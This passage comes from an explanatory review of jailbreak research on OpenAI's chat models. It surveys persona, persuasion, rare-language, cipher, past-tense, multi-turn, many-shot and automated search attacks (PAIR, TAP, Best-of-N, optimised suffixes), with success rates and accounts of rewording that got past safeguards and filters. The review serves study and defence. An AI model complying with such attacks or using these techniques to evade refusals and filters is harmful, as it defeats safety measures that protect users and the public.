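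Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both models, and the earliest had been online for over 240 days. Shen and colleagues also tested 129 obscure prompts from the smaller groups on GPT-3.5 and found 16 that succeeded more than 95% of the time, which a company would have missed if it had blocked only the famous ones.

The average success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 67.1% for the June 2023 version to 10.3% for the November version, although the model answered about as many direct questions as before. The November version even refused a simple sum when Shen and colleagues attached one of the failed prompts to it. They inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the prompts themselves. Light rewording often got past it, raising the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. The safeguard apparently detected familiar wording, and the underlying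 weakness remained. Shen and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on later versions of GPT-4.

The old prompts now work much less often. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025) reports that the reasoning version of the model responded safely in more than 99% of tests that inserted known jailbreaks into forbidden requests. The version without reasoning did so in roughly 93% to 95%. OpenAI ran these tests itself using published jailbreaks, so they do not show how the model would have handled a new persona. People kept writing them. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), which draws partly on attacks its researchers collected in a contest, lists impersonation and fictional scenarios as one of seven families of jailbreaks.

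### Fictional framing and false authority

Fictional framing places the forbidden request inside a story, a game or an imaginary experiment, so that answering it looks like part of the fiction. With false authority, the user tells the model that its restrictions do not apply to them or to this session. Both create the same conflict as a persona, and users often combine all three.

In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) studied 78 prompts from a website that collected jailbreaks. Three of the researchers sorted the prompts separately, compared their results and settled on ten patterns in three groups.

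| Group | What the prompt does | Prompts that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretending | Changes the setting but still asks the question, for example through a character or mock research | 76 |
| Privilege escalation | Claims that the restrictions do not apply | 14 |
| Attention shifting | Turns the question into another task, such as continuing a text | 6 |

The numbers add up to more than 78 because many prompts belong to more than one group. Since 76 of the 78 involve pretending, the collection provides little evidence of how well the other two approaches work alone.

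The researchers combined each prompt with 40 questions, five on each of eight subjects, and ran each combination five times, for 15,600 attempts per model. Summaries of the paper disagree about GPT-4's results because the paper contradicts itself. The text gives GPT-4's average success rate as 87.2%, but the results table lists 11,638 successes for GPT-4 (74.6%) and 13,603 for GPT-3.5 (87.2%). The figure in the text is evidently GPT-3.5's.

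Even 74.6% overstates how often the jailbreaks worked. Neither model restricted two of the eight subjects, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, so every attempt on those counted as a success. Without them, GPT-4's rate was 66.1%.

The published version, Liu, Deng and colleagues' *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2024), gives a third figure, an average success rate of 30.2% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, compared with 53.1% for GPT-3.5. This is the better figure to cite for GPT-4, as long as the date is included, because the preprint probably tested the original March version. Success on the June version varied widely by topic, with the prompts working in 3.5% of attempts to get hateful, violent or similarly harmful content and in 100% of attempts on government decisions.

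The two versions of the study also suggest that prompts claiming false authority lost effectiveness faster than fictional ones. In the preprint, prompts that simulate a jailbreak were the most successful of the ten patterns, at 93.5% across both models. Against the June version of GPT-4, they succeeded about 19% of the time, the lowest rate of all, and prompts that claim administrator rights succeeded 21% of the time. Mock research still worked 32% of the time and text continuation about 40%. Liu and colleagues compared the March and June versions directly using Cliff's delta, where 0 means no consistent difference and 1 means that every result fell. The drop was largest for claimed administrator rights (0.65) and simulated jailbreaks (0.59).

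A plausible explanation is that a prompt openly stating that the rules no longer apply is easy to recognise and train against, while a story or a piece of research resembles many legitimate requests. But the evidence is thin. There are only two prompts each for simulated jailbreaks, administrator rights and mock research, and three for text continuation, so the difference between the patterns may just reflect a few individual prompts.

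In the preprint, Liu and colleagues also tested four versions of DAN that users had written between 25 February and 6 March 2023. Version 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, version 7.0 in 196 and version 9.0 in all 200. They think that OpenAI had begun to block the older wording and that users rewrote the prompt to get around this.

Both approaches were still in use in 2025, when *Guarding the Guardrails* classified privilege escalation as a separate family. Continued use doesn't show that they worked. Shida and colleagues provided better evidence in a 2026 experiment, in which familiar prompt elements still worked on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

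### Persuasion

A persuasion attack gives the model a reason to help with a request it would normally refuse. It doesn't need a character or an invented mode, and the prompt can read like an ordinary message from a reasonable person.

The main study of persuasion attacks is *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* by Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024). They listed 40 persuasion techniques, such as appeals to logic and to expert opinion, from research in psychology, communication and related fields. They then trained a language model to reword forbidden requests using these techniques. With up to ten attempts per request, the reworded versions succeeded on at least 92% of requests with each of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the open model Llama-2-7B-Chat. A model did the rewording in this experiment, but people use the same techniques on each other every day and could write such prompts by hand.

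Persuasive prompts are hard for developers to handle because a good reason sometimes should change the answer. A pharmacist who explains why she is asking about an overdose deserves more detail than an anonymous user who gives no reason, but ChatGPT can't check that she is a pharmacist. Training it to disregard what users say about themselves would make it less useful to honest professionals, while if it believed everyone, its refusals would prevent very little misuse.

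This makes persuasion look like a case of competing objectives, in which the aim of being helpful conflicts with the aim of refusing harmful requests. Mismatched generalization could also contribute. If the harmful requests in safety training were mostly blunt, the model might have learned to refuse blunt requests but not the same requests when politely worded. Zeng and colleagues' success rates don't distinguish between the two explanations. Rewording is a further complication because it may make a forbidden request milder, so that the answer no longer gives the attacker what they originally wanted.

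Persuasion still had a large effect in 2025. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. They made two objectionable requests, one for an insult and one for help making a regulated drug, and used classic persuasion techniques in some conversations. The model complied with 33% of the plain requests and 72% of the persuasive ones. With so many conversations, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But GPT-4o mini was not well defended even against plain requests, and persuasion might affect a better-protected model differently.

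### Rare languages

A language is "low-resource" if little text in it is available for training. A large model may still learn to follow instructions in such a language, but its safety training was mostly in English.

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, tested this on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They took 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard test set, and used Google's translation service to translate them into 12 languages, four each from the low-, mid- and high-resource groups. They translated the answers back into English and judged them by hand. The table also includes results for two older attacks they ran on the same instructions.

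| Form of the request | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| English, unchanged | 1.0% |
| Most successful single low-resource language | 53.1% |
| Any of four low-resource languages | 79.0% |
| Any of four mid-resource languages | 21.9% |
| Any of four high-resource languages | 11.0% |
| Public persona prompt, in English | 55.8% |
| Base64 encoding | 0.2% |

The commonly quoted rise from under 1% in English to 79% compares one attempt with four, since the 79% counts a request as answered if any of the four languages worked. Comparing 79% with 11% is fairer, because both allow four attempts, and the gap is still very large. This supports Yong and colleagues' explanation, mismatched generalization, because translation alone had a modest effect and most of the success came from the languages in which safety training was probably thinnest.

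The attack was also less reliable than the persona prompt, because in two of the four low-resource languages about two-thirds of GPT-4's answers were neither refusals nor harmful. The model repeated itself, misread the request, or only identified the language and translated the text. When it did answer, the answer was often coherent and on topic, but less detailed than those the persona prompt produced. Yong and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-4 wrote better in English. They did not investigate why some languages worked and others failed, and poor machine translation may account for part of the difference.

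Unlike the other disguises in this section, a low-resource language is many people's ordinary way of communicating. Yong and colleagues count about 1.2 billion speakers of such languages. If refusals are weaker in these languages, ordinary users get less protection even when they aren't trying to jailbreak anything.

Yong's 2025 review of nearly 300 papers, *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, found that safety research on other languages was falling further behind research on English. This gives some reason to expect the weakness to persist in newer models, but the evidence is indirect because the amount of research doesn't show how the models behave.

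### Ciphers and past-tense wording

Attackers can also write a request in a cipher or other encoding, which exploits the same gap in safety training as rare languages. In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) tested several ciphers on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some got past GPT-4's safety training almost every time in several of the subject areas the researchers tried. GPT-4 was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 because it was better at reading the ciphers. Wei and colleagues likewise found that GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to understand their encoded requests.

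The most effective prompt that Yuan and colleagues found only led the model to behave as though it were using a cipher. It contained no real cipher, yet it did better than genuine ciphers in almost every comparison. A failure by GPT-4 to recognise disguised text cannot explain that result. Some of the success of cipher prompts may instead come from the role they give the model, which would make them partly persona prompts.

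Simple encodings can also stop working quickly. In spring 2023, Base64 succeeded on 34% of Wei and colleagues' requests to GPT-4, but on only 0.2% of Yong and colleagues' requests to the June version. The two studies used different requests, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly, but that difference probably doesn't explain such a large drop. Yong and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had trained the model against published attacks. The public persona prompt's success rate fell much less, from 75% to 56%.

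Rewording a harmful request in the past tense can get a model to answer it, even though the rewording doesn't disguise the request. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion rewrote 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests. When the researchers tried up to 20 rewordings of each request, it gave at least one harmful answer for 88% of the requests, according to a GPT-4 judge.

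GPT-4o's safety training must have included a great deal of plain English, so unfamiliar language can't explain the attack's success. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that future-tense questions worked less well, so changing the grammar was not enough by itself. They suggest that the models treated questions about the past as history and therefore as harmless. If so, the model had learned to refuse one way of asking for dangerous information more firmly than it had learned to withhold the information. When they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further on examples that included refusals of past-tense requests, it learned to refuse them.

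Late in 2025, models were still vulnerable to prompts written in unfamiliar forms. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) reported that literary form alone weakened refusals in many of the 25 models they tested. *Guarding the Guardrails* also still lists encoding and obfuscation as a family of jailbreaks. So developers have closed individual gaps, such as Base64 in GPT-4, but other prompts of this kind can still work.

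### Two classifications of the same prompts

Researchers have no agreed way of sorting these attacks. Wei and colleagues sort them by the two weaknesses. Rao, Naik and colleagues (2023), in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, sort them by the level of language on which they work, and they give their own labels to the prompts from Wei and colleagues' study. Their five levels are:

- orthographic, meaning how the text is written or encoded;
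- lexical, meaning particular words or strings of characters;
- morpho-syntactic, meaning the structure of a sentence or text;
- semantic, meaning what an instruction literally says;
- pragmatic, meaning what the context implies, as in role play or persuasion.

The following comparison uses some of the prompts that both groups classified.

| Prompt | Weakness (Wei and colleagues) | Level of language (Rao and colleagues) |
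|---|---|---|
| Standard encoding | Mismatched generalization | Orthographic |
| Unusual output format | Mismatched generalization | Semantic |
| Discouraging the language of refusal | Competing objectives | Semantic |
| Steering the opening of the answer | Competing objectives | Morpho-syntactic |
| Restricting the style of the answer | Competing objectives | Orthographic and pragmatic |
| Role play | Competing objectives | Pragmatic |

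Both schemes keep encodings well apart from role play, as anyone who reads the prompts probably would, but they group the prompts in between differently. Rao and colleagues' semantic class contains one attack on each weakness, so a developer who knew only that a prompt was "semantic" would not know which weakness to work on. The competing objectives class includes prompts from several levels of language.

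Some prompts fit more than one class even within a single scheme. Rao and colleagues place style restrictions and requests for poems in two classes each, and they allow a prompt to carry several labels. That seems unavoidable, given that 71% of Liu and colleagues' 78 prompts used more than one of the ten patterns. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) also allows several labels per prompt by training a separate classifier for each type of jailbreak, and reports accuracy above 80% for every label.

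A scheme can also be too coarse even if it covers every attack. Rao and colleagues believe that their five levels cover every attack by someone who cannot see inside the model, since any prompt is made of language. But when they classify Shen and colleagues' collection of prompts that users had shared online, they name eight groups, from the original DAN to prompts built around invented worlds, and put them all in the pragmatic class. Nearly all of the collection therefore gets the same label.

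The most useful idea in Rao and colleagues' scheme is to separate technique from intent. An attacker can use a persona to get instructions for a crime, a racist joke or a company's confidential system prompt, and can also get each of those with other techniques. (Rao and colleagues use "jailbreak" more broadly than most, and include attacks that only stop an application from doing its job.) *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) criticizes most taxonomies for describing a prompt's form or how it was generated while neglecting the attacker's aim. Its own scheme assigns harmful prompts to established types of cyberattack, such as phishing. This would help a security team judge how serious a prompt is, but two prompts with the same aim may need different fixes.

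Whether to classify prompts by their wording or by the weakness they exploit depends on what the classification is for. Two people can agree that a prompt contains a persona without a theory of why the persona works. The weakness has to be inferred, and the inference can be wrong, as with the cipher prompt that contained no cipher. Establishing the weakness takes an experiment, such as Wei and colleagues' test with a neutral greeting.

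To fix the model, though, the weakness a prompt exploits matters more than its wording. A past-tense request makes only a small change in verb forms, so a classification by wording would group it with prompts that exploit unfinished sentences. But it seems to work for a different reason, and adding refusals of past-tense requests to the training data largely fixed the problem. GPT-3.5's November 2023 safeguard followed the wording too closely. It blocked prompts that users had already posted, but small changes got many of them through again.

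A developer who receives a new jailbreak could reasonably record its wording first, with as many labels as it needs, and treat the weakness it exploits as a hypothesis to test. *Guarding the Guardrails* shows how hard it is to classify jailbreaks by mechanism without first describing their wording. It defines each of its seven families by the main mechanism that gets past the safeguards, but "encoding and obfuscation" describes what a prompt looks like, while "goal-conflicting attacks" describes why it works, so an encoded request with conflicting goals could go in either family.

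## Long conversations, many examples and automated search

Handwritten jailbreaks usually consist of one short message. Other attacks use many turns of conversation, many examples inside one prompt, or many attempts by a program. Training does not make a model refuse every time, so extra attempts help an attacker even if nothing else changes. Long conversations and long prompts also exploit weaknesses that short messages do not reach.

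The attacks differ in the access they need. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's answers, as any ChatGPT user does. In a white-box attack, the attacker can also inspect the model's internals and calculate how changes in the input would affect the output. Outsiders had only black-box access to GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so they had to develop white-box attacks on an open model and then try the resulting inputs on GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

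### Gradual escalation over several turns

Crescendo is a jailbreak spread over a conversation. The user begins with an innocent question about a subject and moves towards the forbidden request in small steps that build on the model's replies. Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) described it in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. It needs only an ordinary chat, because the user can read each reply, and see whether the model has refused, before choosing the next question.

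The researchers first tried Crescendo by hand on ten forbidden tasks, with at most four attempts at each. It worked for all ten on ChatGPT with GPT-4. Across seven chat services and open models, it worked for 69 of the 70 combinations of task and system. In two of Google's cases, the model wrote the forbidden answer but a separate filter caught it.

To find out why the attack works, Russinovich and colleagues examined Llama-2 70B, an open model. They chose a mild target, a paragraph containing a swear word, and led up to it with two questions. They measured how likely the model was to begin its final answer by agreeing. The probability was 99.9% with both earlier questions and 17.3% without the first. It fell below 1% when they kept both but named the swear word in the final question instead of referring back to the model's own text.

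They suggest that related content builds up in the conversation until it overrides the safety training. The drop from 99.9% to 17.3% supports this, but the drop to below 1% fits less well, because the earlier conversation had not changed. An explicit word in the user's message was apparently enough to bring back the refusal. So Crescendo may work partly because safety training covered explicit requests better than requests whose meaning depends on earlier turns, which would be a case of mismatched generalization. But this was one short example on one model, and the researchers measured only how the answer would begin.

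The researchers also automated Crescendo, with GPT-4 writing the questions and judging the answers. They ran the program against GPT-4 ten times for each of 50 harmful requests, with up to ten turns per run. On average, 56.2% of the runs succeeded, and at least one run succeeded for 49 of the 50 requests. In the paper's summary, they claim 29–61% higher performance on GPT-4 than other techniques. These percentages are the gap as a share of Crescendo's success rate. The gap was 16 to 34 percentage points.

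Some successes did not depend on escalation. For each of another 15 tasks, the program's quickest success against GPT-4 took between one and seven turns. Two tasks, an article denying the harm of self-injury and a post calling climate change a hoax, took only one turn, so GPT-4 may have barely refused these requests to begin with.

*Guarding the Guardrails* notes that escalation is hard to detect because the user's intent is spread over messages that look harmless one at a time, and that developers have mostly tested their defences on single messages. In the study, 48 students attacked a small Italian model in 1,364 conversations, which contained about three adversarial prompts each on average. A filter that reads each user message separately could miss an escalating attack completely, but a filter on the answers has a better chance because the forbidden text must eventually appear there.

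### Prompts filled with examples

Many-shot jailbreaking uses a single long prompt, which the attacker fills with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions and ends with the real request. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) studied prompts with up to hundreds of these examples in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. The attacker needs no feedback from the model, but does need enough examples and a model with a large context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Such windows had only recently become available at the time of the study.

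The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without further training. For example, someone who wants invoices summarised in a certain style can show the model a few summaries, and it will imitate them. *Many-shot jailbreaking*, Anthropic's summary of its research, describes the attack as a special case of in-context learning. Following the pattern of the examples conflicts with refusing, so the attack is another case of competing objectives.

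Anil and colleagues found that the effect of adding examples follows a power law, roughly of this form:

−log P(harmful answer) ≈ C × n^(−α)

Here n is the number of examples, and C and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. The left side is large when the harmful answer is very unlikely and approaches zero as that answer becomes certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 8 and α is 0.5. Each fourfold increase in examples then halves the left side, and the probability of the harmful answer is about 2% with 4 examples, 14% with 16, 37% with 64 and 61% with 256.

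The law therefore describes the probability that a model assigns to a particular harmful answer, but it does not directly describe the attack success rate, which also depends on a judge. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same relationship in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, so the law is less likely to be peculiar to the models in the original study.

The original evidence on GPT-4 is narrower than the attack's reputation suggests. Anil and colleagues got instructions for building weapons from Anthropic's Claude 2.0, but their published curves for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from a psychopathy evaluation. Those curves show that examples could shift the models' answers, but they don't measure how often the models would give dangerous instructions.

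Russinovich and colleagues rebuilt the attack to compare it with Crescendo. The full prompt was about four times too long for the standard GPT-4, so they used a version with a larger context window and cut the number of examples. On average, 37.0% of attempts succeeded, and 86% of requests got a harmful answer in at least one of ten attempts. They didn't have the original code or examples, so the original attack might have done better.

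Anil and colleagues also found in their preprint that the attack tended to work better on larger models. This fits the explanation, since larger models are usually better at learning from examples. The finding also supports Wei and colleagues' argument that scale alone would not solve the problem.

The weakness is hard to train away because it is linked to a useful ability. Rylan Schaeffer, a co-author of the study, reports that fine-tuning the model against the attack only raised the number of examples an attacker needed and left the scaling law in place. In the invented case above, doubling C would quadruple the number of examples needed, which a larger context window could accommodate. Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

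### Strings found by search on open models

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that a program could find jailbreaks by searching for a string of characters to add to a forbidden request. The strings often look like nonsense, but they are chosen to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Wei and colleagues had exploited the same weakness by hand.

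The search is a white-box attack. It uses gradients, which indicate how a small change at each position would affect the model's output, and only someone with the model's internals can calculate them. The program needs no example of the harmful answer, because it only tries to minimise one quantity:

−log P(agreeable opening, given the request and the string)

Zou and colleagues ran the search on 25 requests at once to find a string that did not depend on the wording of any one request. They then tried the string on 100 new requests, and it worked on 98% of them with Vicuna-7B, an open model, and on 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. A single string could therefore be a universal jailbreak for the model used to find it.

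More surprisingly, strings found on open models also worked on closed ones. Zou and colleagues prepared strings on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open family, and tried them on 388 requests to the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| What the researchers sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% |
| Request and a string from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| Request and a string from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% |
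| Request and three strings joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% |
| At least one of four strings worked | 86.6% | 46.9% |

In the last row, the attacker gets up to four tries, so the figure is not the success rate of any one string. Joining strings helped against GPT-3.5 but not against GPT-4, which more often failed to parse the request and replied with a clarifying question. The paper's overview gives slightly higher figures, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. The table's figures are better to cite because the paper shows which strings produced them.

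The search took a lot of computation, but all of it ran on the open models, so OpenAI would have seen only the few finished prompts. Keeping a model's internals secret therefore gave less protection than it might seem to.

### One model rewriting prompts for another

A program can also search for jailbreaks without access to any model's internals, using only the text that any user would see. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) uses one language model to attack another. The attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it is not, the attacker model receives the answer and the verdict and tries again.

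Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced PAIR in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. In a later version of the paper, they allowed at most 90 prompts for each of 100 forbidden requests. PAIR succeeded on 51% of the requests with GPT-3.5 and 48% with a January 2024 preview of GPT-4 Turbo, which they label GPT-4. Successful attacks on the GPT-4 Turbo preview took 23.7 prompts on average.

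PAIR's attacker model uses role play, appeals to logic and claims of authority, much like people who write jailbreaks by hand. It therefore exploits familiar weaknesses rather than new ones, but it does so more cheaply, at less than three US cents per jailbreak of Vicuna, and continues after a few failed attempts.

Chao and colleagues also tried ten of the most successful prompts from a public jailbreak website. On average, these worked on only 3% of requests to the same GPT-4 model, which suggests that OpenAI had become much better at defending against well-known prompts. But the comparison exaggerates the advantage of new prompts, because they tried each public prompt only once per request, while PAIR could make up to 90 attempts.

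TAP, or Tree of Attacks with Pruning, extends PAIR. At each step the attacker model writes several variations of its prompt, and another model discards those that are no longer requests for the forbidden information. The program then continues from the most promising of the rest. *Tree of Attacks*, which Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024, compares the two programs on the same 50 requests.

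| Target | TAP: success | TAP: average prompts | PAIR: success | PAIR: average prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 76% | 23.1 | 56% | 37.7 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |

GPT-4o was no harder to attack than GPT-4 in this test. TAP succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4o and 90% of requests to GPT-4, but this is a difference of only two requests out of 50, too small to show that GPT-4o was weaker. Against Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, TAP succeeded on only 60% of requests and needed 116 prompts on average.

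Mehrotra and colleagues also tested TAP with parts removed. When the attacker model wrote only one variation at a time, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. When the program stopped discarding off-topic prompts, success fell only to 72%, but the average number of prompts rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Writing several variations therefore contributes more to success, while discarding off-topic prompts mainly reduces the number of prompts needed.

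Adding Llama Guard, a safety classifier that screened the target's answers, made little difference to TAP's success rate. TAP still succeeded on 84% of requests to GPT-4 and 96% to GPT-4o, though the average number of prompts to GPT-4o rose to 50. A search that gets feedback from the whole system can look for prompts that get past both the model and the filter. Llama Guard was fairly small, so this result does not show that every classifier would do as badly.

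### Repeated random variation

Best-of-N is the simplest of the automated attacks. A program makes random changes to how a forbidden request looks, such as its capitalization, while keeping it readable, and sends new versions until one gets a harmful answer. It needs black-box access to the model and a judge to determine when to stop. Unlike PAIR and TAP, it doesn't use failed attempts to improve later ones.

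Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested the attack in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* on 159 harmful requests and checked the flagged answers by hand. They counted an answer as a success if it contained relevant information, even if incomplete. The attack worked on 50% of requests to GPT-4o within 100 attempts, at a cost of about $9, and on 89% within 10,000. With up to 7,200 attempts, it also worked on 56% of requests presented to GPT-4o as images and 71% of those presented as speech.

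Chance affects the results because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. To account for this, Hughes and colleagues also sent the original requests 500 times unaltered. On the three models they compared, altering the text produced between 3.5 and 22 times as many successes as resending it unchanged. Whether a model refused evidently depended in part on details of the prompt that don't affect its meaning. Trying a variety of changes mattered more than using any particular one. When the researchers resent a successful prompt, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time.

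Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to these results as well, but it concerns attempts and not examples:

−log(attack success rate) = a × N^(−b)

N is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants. The attack's success rates on GPT-4o, 50% at 100 attempts and 89% at 10,000, would put b at about 0.39. The researchers fitted curves to the first 1,000 attempts and used them to predict success at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. They suggest that the attack might eventually work on any request, but say this needs confirmation at much larger numbers of attempts.

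Later work gives reason for caution about that suggestion. The program stopped trying a request once it succeeded, so the attempts were not a simple independent sample. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) suggests this may be why two methods of estimating the exponent disagreed more for Best-of-N than for other data.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that the success rate does not follow a clean power law. Averaging over requests of unequal difficulty can produce a similar curve, because attacks succeed early on the easy requests and the hard ones remain. The small number of requests also distorts the end of the curve. At 89% success, only about 17 of the 159 requests were left, too few to show much about what another 10,000 attempts would do.

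Thousands of garbled versions of one forbidden request are also easy to notice. A company that monitors its traffic could close the account long before the 10,000th attempt, so the highest rates may be a better measure of the model than of what a ChatGPT user could have done. The 50% rate at 100 attempts is more worrying in practice. The company would also be less likely to notice a Crescendo conversation of a few turns.

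### How the attacks compare

| Attack | Target | Attempts per request | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo, automated | GPT-4 | 10 conversations | 98% |
| Many-shot, as rebuilt for the Crescendo study | GPT-4 | 10 prompts | 86% |
| Strings from open models | GPT-4 (March 2023) | up to 4 prompts | 46.9% |
| PAIR | GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | up to 90 prompts | 48% |
| TAP | GPT-4 (June 2023) | 28.8 prompts on average | 90% |
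| TAP | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 16.2 prompts on average | 94% |
| Best-of-N | GPT-4o | up to 100 prompts | 50% |
| Best-of-N | GPT-4o | up to 10,000 prompts | 89% |

The table doesn't rank the attacks, because the studies used different requests, judges and versions of the models. For example, PAIR's success rate on models in the GPT-4 family was 48% in Chao and colleagues' study and either 44% or 60% in Mehrotra and colleagues', depending on the model version. Russinovich and colleagues' tests of PAIR gave 40% for an average run and 76% when one success in ten runs was enough.

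Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons across studies. TAP beat PAIR on every OpenAI model that Mehrotra and colleagues tested, and Crescendo beat PAIR and the many-shot attack on GPT-4. But in both cases the researchers had invented the winning attack, so they had more reason to tune it than the attacks they compared it with.

These rates were measured on models that ChatGPT no longer uses, and they are weak evidence about the models that replaced them. The conditions that the attacks exploit still exist, since ChatGPT keeps earlier turns in context, learns from examples in a prompt and can answer the same question in different ways.

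### Why a jailbreak can transfer between models

Transfer means that a jailbreak developed on one model also works on another. Researchers have observed it many times but have not established why it happens. Zou and colleagues' main explanation is that Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which made it a partial copy of GPT-3.5. In research on image recognition, attacks transfer especially well between a model and its copies.

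The results fit this explanation in part. The strings from Vicuna and Guanaco worked far better on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2, where at least one string succeeded on only 2.1% of requests. But they also succeeded on 66% of requests to PaLM 2, a Google model, and ChatGPT's answers do not obviously account for that. (The researchers checked eight answers from PaLM 2 for each prompt, which raised its rate.)

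Zou and colleagues proposed making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and testing whether strings from each copy worked better on its original. They found that strings from open models trained on Claude's answers transferred best on average to a group of closed models, but that average can't show whether the strings were especially effective on Claude.

Zou and colleagues also raise the possibility that models trained on similar text learn similar fragile patterns, whether or not one copied the other. This would explain why some strings worked on models from several companies, but not why the success rates differed so much, unless the companies' safety training or filters were responsible. Claude's chat service, for example, appeared to screen some prompts before they reached the model.

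The strings may also have worked partly through their ordinary meaning. Some contained fragments readable as instructions about how to start an answer, which any model that follows English instructions might respond to. As the search went on, the strings first became more effective against closed models and then less effective, even though they fit the open models at least as well as before. This suggests that the later changes exploited peculiarities of the open models that the closed ones did not share.

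Readable prompts have tended to transfer between models better than optimised strings. When Chao and colleagues took jailbreaks developed on Vicuna and tried them on the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, 27% of PAIR's prompts worked, compared with 4% of the optimised strings. Mehrotra and colleagues found that 7 of 49 prompts from TAP and 8 of 47 from PAIR carried over from Vicuna to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but none of 50 strings did. They suggest that the strings may have failed because they have no natural meaning or because companies had updated their models to resist them.

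Updates probably explain some of the decline for GPT-4, since Zou and colleagues had told OpenAI about the strings and expected their published examples to stop working. If updates were the whole explanation, later versions of GPT-3.5 should also have been more resistant. But Mehrotra and colleagues found that 4 of 50 strings (8%) worked on the June 2023 version, while Chao and colleagues reported a 57% success rate for the November version. The two studies used different requests and judges, so comparing them can't show whether the model became more or less resistant.

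Transfer also varies with the task. Russinovich and colleagues took the user's messages from Crescendo conversations that had succeeded against other models and sent them to GPT-4 unchanged. The messages worked at least 90% of the time for one political task and almost never for some others. Many of them referred to text that the original model had written but GPT-4 had not, so the test probably understates how well the general approach transfers.

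### A string, a template or a method

Researchers may report a string, a template or a method, depending on what they found. A string is a fixed piece of text, such as a nonsense suffix or the exact prompt that succeeded in a Best-of-N search. A template is a reusable text with a space for the forbidden request, like the public persona prompts. A method is a way of producing new prompts, such as PAIR or TAP. People call all three jailbreaks, but a company learns something different about its model from each when it is reported.

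A string is the easiest to pass on. The company can test it on the same version of the model, though one attempt may not be enough. A Best-of-N prompt that works 20% of the time fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so an engineer who tried it five times could easily conclude that the report was wrong. Blocking a string is also easy, but it only stops people who use that exact text.

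The company has to test a template with a range of requests, because it may work for insults and fail for weapons. It also has to test changes to the wording, because these often defeated GPT-3.5's safeguard in Shen and colleagues' study. The examples in a many-shot prompt are even easier to replace, and Anil and colleagues found that the attack still worked when the examples' format, style and subject changed.

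A report of a method may contain no text worth blocking, because PAIR writes new prompts each time and Crescendo's questions depend on the model's replies. To reproduce the result, the company needs the program or a full description of it, the version of the target, the requests, the judge and the number of attempts. The finding is a rate, such as success on 48% of requests within 90 prompts. To check a repair, the company has to run the method again with at least as many attempts, and preferably let it adapt to the repair, because resending the prompts that worked before isn't an adequate test.

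One piece of research can contain fixed texts, templates and methods. Zou and colleagues' strings were fixed texts, but each worked with many different requests, so an attacker could also use them as templates. Their search program was a method. Even if OpenAI blocked every string in the paper, anyone with an open model and enough computing power could still run the program to look for more.

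## How the success of a jailbreak is measured

Researchers usually sum up a jailbreak in one number, the attack success rate. In its most common form, this is:

attack success rate = (requests with at least one answer judged harmful within K attempts) ÷ (requests tried)

A jailbreak's measured success rate depends on the attack and the model. It also depends on which requests the researchers try, how many attempts they allow per request (K), who or what judges the answers, and whether an answer has to be useful to count as a success.

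Some studies count the share of attempts that succeed instead of the share of requests. The two rates can differ greatly on the same data. In the automated Crescendo test on GPT-4, the attack succeeded in 56.2% of attempts and on 98% of requests.

### The number of attempts

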